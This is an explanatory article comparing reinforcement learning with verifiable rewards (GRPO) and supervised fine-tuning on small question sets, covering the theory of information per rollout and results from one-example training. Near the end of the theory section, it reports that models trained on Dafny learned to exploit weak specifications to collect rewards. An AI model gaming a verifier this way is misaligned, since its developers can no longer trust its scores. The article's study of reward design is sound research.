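# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards versus supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, and the use of generated multiple-choice distractors

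## The two training methods and the parts of a multiple-choice item

A language model learns most of what it knows from a very large body of general text, and developers then train it further for particular uses. They have two main ways to do this with a small set of questions whose answers are known. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, a program checks each one against the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

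Suppose a team has 200 science questions written by experts, each with a short reference answer, and no budget for more questions. It could fine-tune a model on those answers, or pay the experts to add worked reasoning and fine-tune on that. It could also have the model try each question many times without seeing the answer, and reward the attempts that get it right. This requires a program that can recognize a right answer, which is harder when the answer is two sentences of explanation than when it is a number. A common solution is to turn each question into a multiple-choice item, with a language model writing the wrong options, so that the program only has to compare letters.

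### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. SFT takes a question together with a demonstration (a written answer, with or without its reasoning) and adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the demonstration become more probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer tokens:

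$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the demonstration, and $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $y_t$ given the question and the preceding tokens. If a reference answer has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. Training lowers the average loss over the 200 questions.

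The logarithm is used mostly to keep the numbers manageable. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the model spread its probability evenly, a nine-token sentence would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, while the logarithm for each token would be about −10.37. Patel also notes that SFT has the same objective as the original training on general text, applied to a smaller and better dataset. The only change to the objective is that the sum can start at the first token of the answer, so that the model isn't trained to write questions.

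For the team with 200 questions, much of SFT's effect depends on what the demonstrations contain. If a demonstration is the single word "nitrogen", SFT raises the probability of that word after that question, but the demonstration doesn't show how to work out the answer. If the demonstration includes an expert's reasoning, SFT trains on every token of it with equal weight, including connecting phrases, even where the reasoning is very different from what the model would have written. Such demonstrations also cost money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, lists the expense of high-quality written responses first among the limitations of SFT.

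### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR needs less from the experts because the model generates its own reasoning. It requires only a question, a final answer, and a verifier, which is the program that checks an attempt and returns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of verifier: those that match a response against a known answer, those that execute generated code, and those that check constraints such as a required format. The 200 questions need the first kind.

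*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm usually used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but its experiments trained on about 144,000 questions and scored attempts with a learned reward model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) coined the name RLVR for training in which a program checks each attempt. It used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on about 30,000 prompts.

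PPO compares each attempt's reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model would normally get from that point. A separate network, comparable in size to the model, is trained to produce this estimate. GRPO doesn't need that network because it samples several attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

One update on one question goes as follows. The model samples a group of complete attempts, known as rollouts; say there are eight. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

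$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Suppose that exactly one of the eight is correct. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed rollout gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven where this calculation divides by eight, gets +2.47 and −0.35, which makes little practical difference.)

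Each advantage then applies to every token of its rollout. A gradient step raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the seven failures, in proportion to the advantages. A failed attempt may contain five correct steps and one arithmetic mistake, but the correct steps receive the same advantage of −0.38 as the mistake.

Mroueh derives the general formula for 0/1 rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). GRPO therefore weights the rarer outcome more heavily. In a group with seven successes and one failure, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Some of that asymmetry comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Patel presents a variant that only subtracts the mean, under which one success in a group of eight would get +0.875 and each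 failure −0.125.

Two devices keep the model from changing too fast or too far. Clipping looks at the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the moment when the model sampled the rollout. GRPO maximises, averaged over tokens and rollouts,

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is that ratio and $\varepsilon$ is a small number; Lambert and colleagues used 0.2 in their PPO runs, which clip in the same way. With that setting, a token in the successful rollout that started at a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once it passes 0.12, and a token in a failed rollout brings no further gain once it falls below 0.08. Clipping only matters when the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts. Shao and colleagues took a single step per batch, and at that step the ratio is still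 exactly 1.

The KL penalty guards against slower drift. It subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the objective. This divergence measures how far the probability distribution of the model in training is from that of a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. DeepSeekMath used a multiplier of 0.04. Lambert and colleagues found that a weaker penalty let the model move further from its starting point, and that the models that moved furthest typically had lower average scores across the whole benchmark suite. The penalty is optional. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO with a multiplier that may be zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the term.

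If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for each rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, which makes every advantage zero. The verifier's result then has no effect on the weights. A KL penalty, if used, can still pull the model back towards the reference, but it adds no information about the question.

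GRPO can therefore learn only from a mixed-outcome group, one that contains both successes and failures. The number of the 200 questions that produce such groups depends on the model's pass rate on each question, which is the share of its attempts that are correct. Liu and colleagues write that verifiers' rewards are often less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

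Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on the model's own outputs, as RLVR does, but uses the SFT loss. The model samples several attempts at each question, the verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. RFT would suit the team if the experts had supplied final answers without reasoning, because the remaining attempts can serve as demonstrations.

Shao and colleagues put all of these methods into one formula, in which each update raises or lowers the log-probability of some text by a certain weight. In SFT the text is the demonstration and the weight is always 1. In RFT the text is the model's own attempt, with weight 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In GRPO the weight is the advantage. For a group of eight attempts at one question, leaving the KL penalty aside, the weights are:

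| Correct attempts | SFT | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | Demonstration: 1 | Nothing to train on | No update |
| 1 of 8 | Demonstration: 1 | The success: 1 | Success: +2.65; each failure: −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | Demonstration: 1 | Each success: 1 | Each success: +1; each failure: −1 |
| 7 of 8 | Demonstration: 1 | Each success: 1 | Each success: +0.38; the failure: −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | Demonstration: 1 | Each success: 1 | No update |

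SFT has its clearest advantage in the top row. When the model never gets a question right, the demonstration is the only source of a correct answer, and the model learns nothing from the question under either method that relies on sampling. In the bottom row, RFT keeps training on questions the model has already mastered, while GRPO does not.

Patel objects that rejection sampling gives the model no signal from its mistakes, and that repeated rounds can narrow its output towards whatever scores well. Shao and colleagues have some evidence on this. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a version of RFT that samples new attempts during training, and that version beat ordinary RFT, on two mathematics benchmarks. However, the GRPO runs also used a learned reward model to grade the attempts, and the questions came from a large fine-tuning collection, so the ranking might not hold for a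 team with 200 questions and a program that only returns 0 or 1.

Experiments on small datasets often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of training that works with any of these methods. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices, where each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. These experiments also often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is the pass rate. The distinction between pass@1 and pass@k at larger $k$ matters because a model can become more reliable without being able to solve anything new. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their model's majority-vote accuracy over many attempts but did not improve its pass@k.

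### The parts of a multiple-choice item

Consider this item:

Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
(A) Oxygen
(B) Nitrogen
(C) Carbon dioxide
(D) Helium

The question is the stem, the correct option, nitrogen, is the key, and the other three options are the distractors. Models rarely pick the distractors equally often. Distractor strength is the share of a model's wrong answers that pick a given distractor. If a model got this item wrong 100 times and chose oxygen in 80 of them, carbon dioxide in 15 and helium in 5, the strengths would be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The model would rarely choose helium, and the item would be close to a choice between nitrogen and oxygen.

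Both training methods can use an item like this. For SFT, the demonstration might be the letter B alone, so the loss covers perhaps one token, or a passage of reasoning that ends in B. For RLVR, the verifier extracts the letter at the end of each rollout and compares it with the key. This check takes little compute and is nearly unambiguous, which explains much of the format's appeal for questions that people would naturally answer in sentences.

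The drawback is that a model can easily guess the correct letter. A model that picks at random among four options will be right in two rollouts out of eight on average, and in a group with two successes, each success gets an advantage of +1.73. The verifier checks only the letter, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer reached by sound reasoning. GRPO then applies the advantage to the whole rollout, so any bad reasoning before the lucky letter also becomes more probable. A reward for a correct final choice reached by flawed reasoning or by luck is called a spurious reward. If the item required a free-form answer, the same model would almost never produce the right words by chance, and the group would most likely give no update.

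### What counts as small

In the experiments most relevant to the team's choice, a small dataset has from one to about a thousand training examples. The papers that introduced the methods used larger datasets, as did much of the research on distractors. Even the two mathematics training sets in Tülu 3, GSM8K and MATH, have about 7,500 problems each.

A smaller dataset also means that the same amount of training repeats each question more often. In their trial runs on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues sampled about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 13 passes over the 7,473 training questions. With only 200 questions, the same number of attempts would mean 500 passes. SFT would show the model the same 200 texts on every pass. RLVR would repeat the questions and their keys just as often, but it would sample new attempts each time.

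## What theory says a small dataset can teach under each method

How much a model can learn from a small dataset depends on what each training signal contains, and the signals in SFT and RLVR are very different. Training on the same 200 questions 500 times doesn't give the model 500 times as much to learn.

### Bits per demonstration and bits per attempt

Information theory measures a signal by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Every token of an SFT demonstration can carry information, whereas an entire RLVR rollout receives a single reward of 0 or 1, which carries at most one bit.

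The main statement of this argument is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines wrote in September 2025. It compares how much information each episode provides, where an episode is one training text or one rollout. This amount grows with the number of tokens in supervised learning but stays constant in policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, however long the rollout is. With episodes of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning.

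The derivation is short. The update from one rollout is the product of a direction $S$, which would make that rollout more probable, and the advantage $A$. The direction depends only on the model and the text it has just written. Only the advantage depends on the reward function $R$, which the model doesn't know, so

$$I(S \cdot A;\, R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, or how uncertain it was beforehand. A 0/1 reward has at most one bit of entropy, which it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 0.1 the reward carries 0.47 bits, and at 0.01 it carries 0.08 bits. If the model always fails, the reward is certain in advance and carries no information.

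For the team with 200 questions, Thinking Machines' rule of thumb of about one bit per token gives a rough comparison. If each demonstration has 300 tokens, the model would need to store at most about 60,000 bits to memorise the set. One pass of GRPO with eight rollouts per question yields at most 1,600 bits.

However, the team can sample thousands of rollouts from one question without anybody writing anything. The rewards can't reveal more about a question than its answer key does. The key to a four-option question holds two bits, so the keys to 200 such questions hold 400 bits in total, however many rollouts the model produces. Counting one bit per rollout would give a much looser limit of 100,000 bits for 100,000 rollouts, which is more than the demonstrations hold. Later rollouts add computation, because they sort the model's own lines of reasoning by whether they reach the correct answer.

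SFT on the bare letters would have the same 400 bits to learn from. Its informational advantage therefore comes entirely from the experts' written reasoning, which costs money. RLVR instead requires computation, sometimes a lot of it. The online essay *bits per sample* breaks learning efficiency into samples per unit of computation and bits per sample, and reinforcement learning is usually worse on both.

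*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the extra bits in a demonstration are not useful. A demonstration has no label showing which of its features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to store the phrasing along with the method. In RLVR, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, while the rest vary at random and cancel out over many rollouts.

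They tested this by restricting how much the model could change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems, through an adapter with only 13 trainable parameters. GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the results were 95% and 84%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, far too little to hold the content of 7,500 problems, so GRPO must mostly have changed how the model used abilities it already had. Some of the gain may come from answer format, since the same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K under another evaluation setup. The experiment also limited the number of trainable parameters while keeping the data plentiful, so it supports the account of what SFT stores more than any claim about training on 200 questions.

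*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, similarly argues that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task. It cites as evidence that SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well in practice than policy gradients, even though SFT has a loss on every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no information about the task beyond the verifier's decision to keep them. The two methods therefore have much the same information in this comparison and differ in how they use it.

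### When a group of attempts gives a signal

GRPO can only use the verifier's bits when a group has a mixed outcome. If a question has pass rate $p$ and the rollouts are independent, all $G$ of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed-outcome group is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
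|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | over 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a question the model gets right 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it gets right 1% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a training method that treats problems differently by difficulty, counts a problem as medium if at least 80% of its groups are mixed. For groups of eight, this means pass rates between about 0.18 and 0.82. Below a pass rate of about 0.083, more than half of groups of that size give no gradient.

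Real datasets contain many questions at the extremes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies the formula to logged rollouts and estimates that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted. Resampling directly from the logs gave a figure within two percentage points of that estimate. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies models that had too much SFT before RLVR and reports that the wasted share peaked at 85% during training.

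The team should therefore measure each question's pass rate separately. An average pass rate of 0.5 could mean that the model gets all 200 questions right half the time, with 99% of groups mixed. It could also mean that the model always gets 100 questions right and never gets the other 100 right, so no group is mixed and the model learns nothing from RLVR.

A mixed group can still give a poor training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one rollout in eight succeeds, the update's information about success comes from that rollout alone. There are no other successes to average out its peculiarities. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) raises the concern that GRPO gives such a rollout the largest weight even if the model reached the answer by chance.

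The whole update is smaller than that weight suggests. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) shows that for $c$ correct and $m$ incorrect rollouts, the squared length of the gradient contains the factor $cm/(c+m)^2$. The factor is 0.11 for one success in eight rollouts and 0.25 for four, so other things being equal, the group with one success moves the model's parameters about two thirds as far as the group with four.

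Larger groups help with both problems but require more rollouts per question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that at a pass rate of 0.5, about ten rollouts bring the update close to what an unlimited group would give, while at 0.05 it takes about 70. A team with few questions can perhaps run groups that large more easily than a team with many.

### Facts the model never produces

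Suppose one of the 200 answers is the name of an obscure enzyme that the model has never associated with the question. SFT can teach the name from a demonstration, but RLVR can't reward it until the model writes it.

A language model gives every token some probability, so the barrier is how long it takes to sample a correct answer. With 500 rollouts per question, the chance of at least one success is 39% at a pass rate of 0.001 and 5% at 0.0001. The pass rate could easily be far lower when the answer is a specific name that the model has no reason to produce.

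*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, reports 60 runs in which a learner had to memorise a random value between 1 and $N$. Supervised learning needed the same number of episodes whatever the size of $N$, while reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward needed a number that grew in proportion to $N$. This task is the worst case for reinforcement learning because a random number can't be worked out by reasoning, but neither can many facts that a model hasn't learned.

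A low average pass rate is less of an obstacle if the model can solve some of the problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs come with machine-checked proofs. Such programs are scarce, and the models started with a verified pass rate of 9.7%. RLVR that let the models revise their attempts raised it to 31.1%. Tan also used SFT on selected examples to give the models more knowledge before RLVR, which is the order the theory would recommend.

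When the enzyme's name is one of four options, the model only has to choose it, and it will sometimes do so by luck. RLVR can then reinforce the correct choice, although picking a name from a list is a weaker skill than producing it without one.

### How far GRPO raises a pass rate

For questions that the model sometimes gets right, Mroueh works out where repeated GRPO should lead. The analysis follows one question through many rounds, with a KL penalty and without clipping, and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for the advantages computed from the round before. That policy takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by one factor and of every incorrect attempt by a smaller one. Written as odds, the pass rate after round $n$ is

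$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\epsilon}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's pass rate, $\beta$ is the multiplier on the KL penalty and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator of the advantage.

With a starting pass rate of 0.1 and a strong penalty, $\beta = 1$, the first round lifts the rate to 0.76. The second lowers it to 0.53, because the advantages are less extreme when successes are common, and the third lowers it to 0.45, where it stays. At that point, the push from the reward and the pull of the reference model balance. A model that starts at 0 stays at 0, but for starting rates strictly between 0 and 1, Mroueh proves that any such resting point is above the starting rate.

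The formula is a poor predictor of how much a model will improve. In Mroueh's experiment $\beta$ was 0.1, which makes the exponent at least 20 and multiplies the odds by at least 480 million, so any question with a measurable pass rate should have ended with a rate close to 1. Instead, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the GSM8K problems went from 21% to 37.5% on the test questions. Mroueh attributes the gap to statistical and computational error, but two other factors may also have contributed. The theory applies to questions used in training, and the test questions were new. The training rollouts also used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes attempts at the same question very similar and mixed groups rarer. The prediction for questions with a starting pass rate of zero held up better, since their pass rates hardly changed.

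In this idealised form, GRPO makes correct answers more common without making the reasoning behind them any sounder, which matters for multiple choice. Every correct attempt gets the same factor, so the proportions among correct attempts stay the same as in the reference model. If a third of the model's correct answers came from bad reasoning at the start, a third still would at the resting point.

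### What filtered fine-tuning loses with the failures

RFT throws the failures away and fine-tunes on the rest. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to reinforcement learning through a bound with a long history in that field. The reinforcement learning objective is the expected reward of the policy $\pi$. If the attempts $y$ came from some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the objective equals

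$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $x$, $x \ge 1 + \log x$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y) \log \pi(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

With 0/1 rewards, failed attempts contribute nothing to the objective, which leaves the log-probability of the successes. SFT maximises this quantity, so fine-tuning on only the successful attempts raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The result also covers expert demonstrations, if we treat the experts as the reference policy and assume that only correct answers were kept. According to *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025), the result holds only if the reference policy could produce every output that the trained model can.

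The two sides are equal at the start, and the gap between them grows as the model moves away from the reference. A toy example from Qin and Springenberg shows the effect. A player chooses between two levers. The left lever pays 1 on half of its pulls, the right lever always pays 1, and the data come from someone who pulled each equally often. Keeping only the pulls that paid leaves two right pulls for every left pull. SFT copies those proportions, so it pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. That is more than the 3/4 average in the original data but less than the 1 it would earn by always pulling right.

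SFT can't reach the better policy because the filtered data still contain successful left pulls, and a model that never pulls left would have an infinite loss on them. Filtering removed the failures, which would have shown that left is unreliable. RFT would also preserve a habit that gives the right letter half the time, such as eliminating two options and guessing. GRPO also trains on the failures and lowers the probability of pulling the left lever from the first update.

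Repeating the process reduces the damage. Sampling from the new model and filtering again gives four right pulls for every left pull, and another round gives eight, so the policy approaches the best one over several rounds. A single round of RFT on a fixed batch of attempts doesn't get this improvement.

Discarding failures also helps keep training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of filtered SFT to the fact that the log-probability of a success cannot rise above 0, while that of a failure can fall without limit. A method that lowers the probability of failures therefore needs something to stop it from going too far, such as clipping or fresh samples.

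Qin and Springenberg try to keep the simplicity of SFT and recover some of what it loses by giving more weight to successes that are more likely under the current model than under the reference model. This finds the best policy in the lever game. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on 1,000 reasoning traces scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same traces. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is three problems.

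Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that a tighter bound may not produce a better model. They tested a related method that weights each target by the probability the model already gives it. Trained on 10,000 mathematics examples, it gained 15 points over the untrained model, compared with 4 for SFT. Trained on 10,000 medical questions, it fell 2 points below the untrained model, while SFT gained 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to drift away from the original model, and adding a KL penalty turned it into a gain of nearly 11 points. Weighting targets this way may also be a poor way to teach unfamiliar facts, because it favours what the model already finds likely.

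*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) compares the methods by what each one maximises for a question with pass rate $p$. The simplest policy-gradient method maximises $p$ itself, rejection sampling maximises something close to $\log p$, and GRPO maximises something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under rejection sampling, an extra percentage point at a pass rate of 0.01 adds 50 times as much to the objective as one at 0.5, and under GRPO it adds five times as much. At 0.99, an extra point adds half as much as one at 0.5 under rejection sampling, and five times as much under GRPO. In theory, rejection sampling gives the most weight to the hardest questions, but it needs a correct answer to train on, and at a pass rate of 0.01, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time.

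### Predictions that experiments can check

The mixed-outcome formula is the easiest to test. The team can measure pass rates by sampling each question 50 times before training. RLVR should then mostly improve questions with middling pass rates, and questions with no successes should barely improve. If those questions did improve, it would mean that practice on other questions had helped, an effect that the formula and Mroueh's analysis both leave out because they treat each question separately.

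The reinforcement learning signal should also run out sooner on a small dataset. As a question's pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the share of its eight-answer groups that contain both right and wrong answers falls from 99% to 8%, and there are no new questions to replace it. Further passes over the data would then use computation but change the model little.

RFT and GRPO should differ most when the model has habits that succeed only some of the time, and the gap should narrow when RFT resamples after every round. SFT on demonstrations should work best when the model lacks facts. When the model can already do the task but not reliably, SFT should do worse than the number of tokens in the demonstrations suggests.

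All of this assumes that the verifier is right, because an incorrect reward can carry as much information as a correct one. In Tan's first Dafny runs, the share of rewarded programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks.

The largest gap in the theory is that it does not predict how a model will perform on questions outside the training set. A bound on bits limits what the model can learn about the 200 keys, but a higher pass rate on those questions may not carry over to new ones. Two models could absorb the same 400 bits, one by memorising answer letters and the other by reasoning more carefully, and only a test on new questions would distinguish them.

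## Experiments with one to a few hundred training problems

RLVR can improve a model with a single training problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on one problem raised its accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same accuracy.

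The answer to a single training problem contains too little information to teach a model algebra, so the model must already have had most of the ability that the test measured. Much of the later research is about what the training changed.

### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight rollouts for each copy, so every step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. Runs lasted up to 2,000 steps, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation.

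To choose the problem, they first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied between passes. A team with only one labelled problem couldn't do this, but the choice wasn't critical. Of the 14 problems they tried singly, 12 raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. The other two almost never earned a reward, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard, but they still raised accuracy by 18 and 9 points.

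The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the last, which is to take the cube root of 2048, about 12.7. The answer key gives 12.8. The model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. At that pass rate, about 40% of groups of eight attempts contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers, so GRPO had a training signal from the start.

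Correcting the key to 12.7 made little difference (73.4% on MATH500, against 74.8% with 12.8 in the same set of runs). A key of 4, which the model sometimes produced, gave 57.0%, while a very large number that it never produced gave 64.4%. A wrong key does more harm when the model can produce that answer. On a four-option item the model can choose any of the wrong answers, so the team with 200 questions has reason to check its keys carefully before converting them to multiple choice.

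Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising. When the model trained on the sail problem, its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. These later gains need explaining, because a group in which every attempt succeeds produces no update.

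Wang and colleagues point to the entropy loss, an extra term in their objective that encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens, so that it keeps making occasional mistakes. At a pass rate of 0.99, about ten of the 128 groups in each step would still contain a failure, and the only failure in a group gets a large negative advantage. Without the entropy loss, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

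The model overfit the sail problem only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at it. Its reasoning on that problem then turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and at step 1,860 it still scored 74% on MATH500.

The gains vary a great deal between models. This table gives the average accuracy (%) over the six benchmarks, by number of training problems:

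| Model | Untrained | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1,209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | – | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |

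Training on one problem improves the first two models nearly as much as training on 1,209. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B needs 16 problems to come close to its gain from 1,209, and Llama gains little from any number. Each score comes from whichever checkpoint, saved every 20 steps, did best on these same benchmarks, so all the trained models would probably score somewhat lower on new questions.

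Wang and colleagues also tested on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions and the closest test in their study to the team's task. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the geometry problem raised its score from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easy part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the hard part, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered the scores to 42.2% and 29.9%. Most ARC questions have four options, so 33.4% isn't far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

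### How much of the gain was formatting

The scoring program looks for a final answer inside a LaTeX box, but only 60% of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH500 responses contained one. About 40% of its responses ended in repetition, which can prevent the final answer from appearing.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of format by rewarding any response from which the verifier could extract an answer, right or wrong. Training with this reward on only the sail problem raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4% and the six-benchmark average from 17.6% to 29.2%. Rewarding only correct answers raised them to 72.8% and 35.0%. The format reward alone therefore produced about two thirds of the average gain and four fifths of the MATH500 gain. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) similarly reports that a format reward matches a reward for correct answers early in training.

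The missing boxes explain little of this. When a second model judged whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in a response, the untrained model still scored 35.8%. The model may have gained more from learning to finish a solution before it starts repeating itself.

Training for twenty steps with only the entropy loss, without even a format reward, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points to 63.4%. The six-benchmark average rose only to 25.0%, and with further training the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. Training with the entropy loss alone also added 7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 6.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang and colleagues suspect that this method also works by correcting the format, but they did not test this rigorously.

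Prompting did nearly as well as RLVR on the larger model. With the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.4% without any training, against 40.2% after RLVR on the same problem. A small team should try prompting first, because it costs almost nothing. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that scores in several reinforcement learning papers differed from official or standardised ones, and they argue that a trained model should at least beat prompting with worked examples.

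### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and rewarded attempts at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH500:

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority of attempts | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 |
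| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen whatever the model already does often. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because random rewards don't depend on the answer. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. Common behaviors therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it on these problems.

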